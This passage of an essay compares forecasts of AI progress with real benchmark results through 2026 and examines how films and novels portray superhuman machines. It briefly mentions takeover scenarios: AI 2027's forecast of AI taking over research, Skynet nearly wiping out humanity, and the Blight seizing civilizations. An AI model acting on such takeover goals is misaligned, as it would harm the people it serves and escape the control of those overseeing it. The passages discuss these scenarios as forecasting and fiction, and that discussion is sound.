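| 3 | 14% | 8% |
| 5 | 40% | 12% |
| 7 | 72% | 16% |
| 9 | 91% | 20% |

The two forecasts are the same after one step but 71 points apart after nine. Real scores on FrontierMath followed a similar course. The best model scored 2% in late 2024, about 41% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. It gained about 39 percentage points in the first thirteen months and about 53 in the next nine. The odds of a correct answer doubled about every two and a half months in the first period and every two months in the second, which is only a moderate acceleration.

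In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was a reasonable hedge, and it would have helped if progress had slowed. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and he says his forecasts have been more accurate since.

### Forecasts that held up

Other people did anticipate the scores for 2025. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) describes a survey that 421 people answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Epoch AI later compared their median forecasts with the best results at the end of the year.

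| | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, where 1 is an expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

Two forecasts were almost exact, one was too high and two were too low. The forecasters had some help, since OpenAI announced its model o3 while the survey was open, and o3 raised the FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. They were also forecasting only a year ahead. Even so, in August 2025 Todd forecast a lower FrontierMath score for the end of 2026 than they had already forecast for the end of 2025.

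The difference probably lies in who answered. AI Digest found its respondents mainly through its newsletter and social media, and half of them expected machines to beat human workers at every task by 2030. Their success shows that some people could foresee the pace of progress, but it doesn't show that people in general could. Respondents who expected such machines after 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them sooner, so success didn't depend on being right about the distant future.

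A few forecasters expected too much even in this period. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described AI systems taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent within three years. Two of its writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so a year of predicted progress took about a year and a half. They later raised the figure to about 75%.

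The same group then erred in the other direction. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved their forecast dates earlier in April because AI had improved at programming faster than they expected. In November they moved the dates earlier again, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI itself. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calls this acceleration "very unexpected" and puts it five months ahead of the scenario the group had recently found too fast.

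Uncertainty of this kind calls for wide ranges, which few people give. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini asked his readers 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, and had them give ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the answer. One question was what share of competitors in a programming contest the best AI would beat, for which a range of 0 to 100% was certain to be right. Carlini (2025) found that the ranges were so narrow and so scattered that at most half of them could be right, whatever happened. Both believers in rapid progress and sceptics were overconfident.

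Forecasts of AI's effects on the economy have a different record from forecasts of its abilities. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large change in economic output or employment by now. AI Digest's respondents expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. They also expected the leading AI companies to reach $16 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. The economy as a whole barely changed even though businesses were using AI.

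This success in forecasting economic effects is weak evidence that people can judge machine intelligence, because those effects also depend on prices, laws and how quickly firms reorganise. It does show that predicting AI's abilities and predicting its consequences are separate skills. Someone who judged AI by employment figures in 2026 would have missed that it had surpassed the world's mathematicians.

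Forecasters have also had to revise their opinion of how well machines forecast. In 2025 Robert de Neufville, who writes about forecasting, argued that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, and doubted that they could produce insights near the edge of human knowledge. He had changed his mind by August 2026, when AI systems held five of the top ten places in a public forecasting contest (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*).

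## Fiction as a source of expectations about machine intelligence

Few people make numerical forecasts about AI, but most have come across intelligent machines in films or novels. Yudkowsky thinks these stories mislead people about the future but may also help them imagine it. In *My Childhood Role Model*, the essay with the two scales, he describes what he pictured to the right of Einstein, including Deep Thought, a computer in Douglas Adams's comic science fiction that deduced the existence of rice pudding and income tax before anyone could switch it off. He admits that drawing conclusions from such characters is a fallacy, but he suspects that reading about them does some good, because people who don't may get stuck picturing a world in which humans have always existed and always will.

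His evidence is mostly the contrast between himself and Hofstadter. He has also met people who never read science fiction but can imagine minds beyond Einstein, and fans who can't. Even if fans were better at this on average, that might be because people who enjoy imagining strange minds choose to read science fiction.

### Generalizing from fictional evidence

Yudkowsky explains the fallacy in a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. He writes that when he brings up advanced AI, people mention *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots more than half the time. They treat the plot as a historical precedent rather than a prophecy, as if a smart computer really had started a nuclear war on some other planet. But a writer made up the war because it suited the story, so it isn't evidence of what smart computers tend to do.

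Yudkowsky also once made the mistake of treating fiction as evidence. Someone argued that linking brains to computers wouldn't add much intelligence, and cited Tunç Blumenthal, a character in a Vinge novel who has such a link but doesn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Blumenthal had lost most of his hardware, then realised they were arguing about a fictional character.

A novelist also has to choose one outcome, whereas a forecaster can assign probabilities to several. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody in which the hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability and an iron crowbar with 20%. Every added detail makes a plot less likely to come true. A plot that depends on ten independent details, each 80% likely, has only an 11% chance.

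To show how much evidence a detailed plot would need, Yudkowsky supposes that the future in *The Matrix*, where machines keep people in capsules, is a 100-bit claim. Its odds start at one to 2¹⁰⁰, or about one to 10³⁰, and each bit of evidence doubles them. After 98 bits the odds are one to four, a probability of 20%, and seven more bits raise this to 97%. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed just to make the claim worth discussing. Someone who begins by asking whether AI will put us in capsules has skipped that stage, because they took the question from a film rather than from evidence.

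The same objection applies to planet-sized brains, but less strongly. The claim that minds far beyond Einstein are possible is much vaguer than the plot of *The Matrix*, so it needs much less evidence, and the comparison of brains with computer hardware provides some. A novel can alert readers to this possibility, but it can't show how far beyond Einstein a real machine would be, because its author made the imaginary one as clever as the story required.

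### Why plots keep machines near human level

A story needs an uncertain outcome, which is hard to arrange if one side is vastly more intelligent. Yudkowsky quotes Bostrom asking when anyone last saw a film in which humanity goes extinct without warning. Such an extinction may be much more probable than human heroes defeating an army of robots, but it would not make an entertaining film.

Giving the hero a real chance of winning limits how strong the machine can be, and the Elo formula gives a rough idea of how much. A hero with one chance in ten faces an opponent about 400 points stronger, while the best chess engines are around 900 to 1,100 points above the world champion. A writer could choose the rare game that the champion wins, but the audience would see none of the defeats.

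According to the Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), films and television need bodies on screen, and the simplest way to put a machine into a human drama is to give it a human form. A world in which nothing goes wrong makes a dull story, so writers tend towards conflict. Studios also prefer films that resemble earlier successes, which helps explain why the Terminator has shaped the public image of AI since 1984.

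Writing a superhuman character is difficult even without these constraints. Vinge's early story "Bookworm, Run!" is about a chimpanzee with amplified intelligence. He never wrote the important sequel, about the first amplified human. In a passage quoted in Arbital's *Vinge's Law*, he says he once tried something similar and sent it to the magazine editor John W. Campbell, whose rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that writers should keep superhuman characters offstage or show them only as children, in disguise, or senile.

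Yudkowsky formulated a rule, which he calls Vinge's Law, that a character can't be much smarter than the author, for the same reason that a weak chess player can't predict all of Kasparov's moves. The author can partly get around this limit by planting useful objects in earlier chapters for the character to find, choosing only puzzles that the character can solve, or deciding that a clever plan works. The novelist Larry Niven adds that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months, so superhuman speed is easier to write than superhuman thought.

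These tricks can also make intelligence look more powerful than it is. A fictional genius's plan works whenever the author wants it to, but real plans often fail because of something nobody could have known.

Yudkowsky ran into the problem when he wanted to show how much a superintelligence could learn from very little data. He expected that if he described one looking through a webcam, readers would wonder how it could even interpret a flat picture and wouldn't try to work out an answer. So he wrote about a civilization with thousands of Einsteins who think for decades. Readers can imagine many clever people with plenty of time, but the story then shows a larger amount of human thinking instead of a better kind of thinking.

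### How five works handle the problem

Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV*, written in the early 1970s, consists mostly of lectures by a supercomputer that the Pentagon built for war but that has turned to philosophy. Lem's official website, Lem.pl, reproduces the book's instructions for people who come to talk to Golem. It thinks more than a million times faster than a person and can compose an hour-long speech in a few seconds. It usually devotes between a hundredth and a tenth of itself to its visitors, and may ignore a question or end the session without explanation.

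Three seconds at a million times human speed equals about five weeks of continuous human thought. Lem could also spend five weeks writing an hour's lecture, which is Niven's trick. In Lem.pl's *Golem XIV*, Lem says that many of Golem's opinions on the accidental creation of humanity are his own, put more emphatically. Golem's pace and manner are therefore superhuman, but a very clever person could have had its ideas.

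Lem uses silence to represent intelligence he can't write. A second computer, Honest Annie, has apparently become more powerful than anyone imagined and has stopped communicating with people, according to Cannonball Read's *Golem XIV* (2021). Golem eventually disappears too, and nobody in the book can explain how or where it went. Silence avoids giving a superhuman machine human-level ideas, but it doesn't show how large the gap is, since a broken computer would be just as quiet.

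Vinge followed his own advice in *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), a novel in which the laws of nature allow superhuman minds, called Powers, only in the outer parts of the galaxy. Most of the story happens further in, among humans and aliens of roughly human intelligence. Readers learn that a hostile Power called the Blight takes over whole civilizations and kills another Power, but they never follow its reasoning. The heroes can defeat it only with help from another superior mind. They use an ancient weapon that they don't understand, and one of them carries fragments of the dead Power's mind, which help them.

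The magazine Prometheus (1999) asked Vinge how far his pessimism about the Slow Zone, the region where superhuman minds are impossible, was a device to make stories easier to tell. He replied that the great unknown was whether computer hardware would keep improving and whether superhuman intelligence would arrive. The Slow Zone makes the plot possible, but it also represents a future that Vinge took seriously.

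In "Understand" (1991), Ted Chiang tried the approach that Campbell had called impossible by having the superhuman character, Leon, tell the story. After Leon nearly drowns, an experimental hormone repairs his brain and then keeps making him more intelligent. He gains control over his body, finds hidden patterns everywhere, escapes from the government and invents a language to think in. Readers don't learn the language or see the patterns. Leon then fights another man who has had the same treatment, so either could win. His rival destroys him with a single spoken word, which is printed in the story and has no effect on the reader.

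Chiang (2000), a later story in the journal *Nature*, is about human incomprehension. An editor looks back on 25 years in which no human scientist has submitted any original research. People now study devices built by "metahumans" and try to understand why they work. One group investigates a strange signal from a metahuman laboratory with a portable detector that is itself a metahuman device nobody understands. Like *A Fire Upon the Deep*, the story presents results without explaining them, but its plot doesn't depend on a battle, so it doesn't have to give humans a chance of winning.

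*The Terminator* (1984) shows much less of its superior mind. Skynet, a military computer network, has nearly wiped out humanity, and it sends a humanlike robot back in time to kill the mother of the man who will lead the resistance. The robot finds her name in the telephone book and starts killing every woman listed under it. Skynet itself never appears, and any viewer could have thought of its plan. The mother eventually crushes the robot in a factory press. Viewers see great strength and persistence, which suit a chase, but hardly any superhuman thinking. Yudkowsky similarly complains that *The Matrix* leads people to picture robot armies winning a long war, when a superintelligence might win at once.

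### Studies of hopes and fears

Researchers who study AI in fiction have mostly asked what people hope and fear. In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 works, both fiction and non-fiction, and sorted their themes into four pairs:

| Hope | Fear |
|---|---|
| Living much longer | Losing one's identity |
| A life free of work | Becoming redundant |
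| Machines that fulfil every desire | People no longer needing one another |
| Power over others | Machines turning against us |

None of these categories describes how intelligent the machine is, since a robot slightly cleverer than its owner and a planet-sized brain could both turn against people.

The Royal Society's report, which has a similar focus, summarises four workshops held in 2017 and 2018 with more than 150 experts. They discussed an analysis of subtitles from over 100,000 films, which found that control, or the loss of it, is a recurring theme in films about AI. The report concentrates on the English-speaking West but notes that the best-known intelligent machine in Japan is Doraemon, a friendly blue robot cat. It also names exceptions to the humanlike robot, including the Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which govern a society and have no single body.

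Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022) came closer to the question of ability in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, where they classified 115 fictional AI systems with the help of critics and writers. But they chose the systems partly to make the sample diverse in intelligence, so it can't show how common vastly superior machines are in fiction.

Cave and Dihal, with Coughlan, then surveyed 1,078 people in the UK for *Scary Robots*, before ChatGPT existed, to test how familiar the eight themes were to the public. The statement closest to the gap above was that AI "might enable computers to become more powerful than us". Of the respondents, 44% had heard this idea, 45% were concerned about it and 7% were excited. Thirty per cent thought it likely to come true and 16% thought it unlikely. "More powerful" could mean more intelligent, better armed or in charge,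 and respondents were not asked how much more powerful computers might become.

The survey also can't show that these opinions came from films. When Cave and colleagues asked people to describe AI to a friend, a quarter of the 622 answers mentioned robots, but only 14 mentioned fiction. More recent fears may have little to do with fiction. In a UK survey reported by Euronews (2026), four in ten people thought AI had more disadvantages than advantages, and one of the researchers emphasised worries about jobs, especially for young people.

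Fiction plays a larger role in interviews, perhaps because people have more time to talk. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, half of them in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25. None studied a technical subject. Only 15 liked science fiction, but 50 brought it up without prompting. Eight said it hadn't influenced them, though seven of them still mentioned it. One student said *The Terminator* had influenced him even though he hadn't seen it.

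Vicsek and Pinter asked separately what the students could imagine and what they expected. The students found terrible futures easier to describe than good ones. They imagined uprisings and machine dictatorships, but their good futures mostly contained robots that cook and clean, a small step beyond robot vacuum cleaners. Few students expected the film plots to come true. Only two considered science fiction highly realistic, and six considered it entirely unrealistic. Most thought it exaggerated real problems, and they typically placed its worst futures 100 to 200 years away. This supports Yudkowsky's observation that people can have a film in mind without believing it, though the study covered only young, educated people in one city.

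### Estimates of ability

There is very little evidence on whether fiction changes how capable people think machines are or could become. The most relevant experiment measured something slightly different. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch either *Robot and Frank*, about an ageing jewel thief and the robot that looks after him, or a film with no robots. The students then rated, from 1 to 5, how clear an idea they had of what service robots could do for old people. Those who had watched *Robot and Frank* scored a full point higher, and the difference was almost as large two weeks later.

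A clear idea can still be wrong, and Appel and colleagues didn't test whether the students overestimated or underestimated real robots. The film also had no detectable overall effect on the students' willingness to use one. The service robot in the film, which helps an old man, is far less capable than a superintelligence would be.

Appel and colleagues also describe experiments in which David Rapp's team put true and false information into stories. Readers later used this information to answer questions about the real world, though less often when the story was a fantasy than when its setting was ordinary. Fiction might spread false ideas about machine ability in the same way, but the experiments weren't about machines. ASU News' *Friend or foe?* describes a study in which what people were told about an AI before using it affected how effective they found it. But they had more reason to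 believe those statements than they would have to believe a film, because the statements described the system they were about to use.

Nobody seems to have tested Yudkowsky's suspicion that science fiction helps people imagine minds beyond Einstein. Researchers could test it by having some people read *Golem XIV*, others watch *The Terminator* and a third group do neither, then asking all of them how often the world chess champion would win or draw against the best program. Chess ratings give an approximate answer, so the results would show whether either work made people's estimates of the program's advantage more accurate or only larger.

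The Budapest interviews show one clear change in beliefs about AI's abilities. In 2021–22 the students often assumed that AI wouldn't produce real art in the foreseeable future, if ever. By 2024–25 that assumption had largely disappeared, and some worried that AI was already taking over artistic work. Films about intelligent machines had existed all the students' lives, but in the meantime many had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney.
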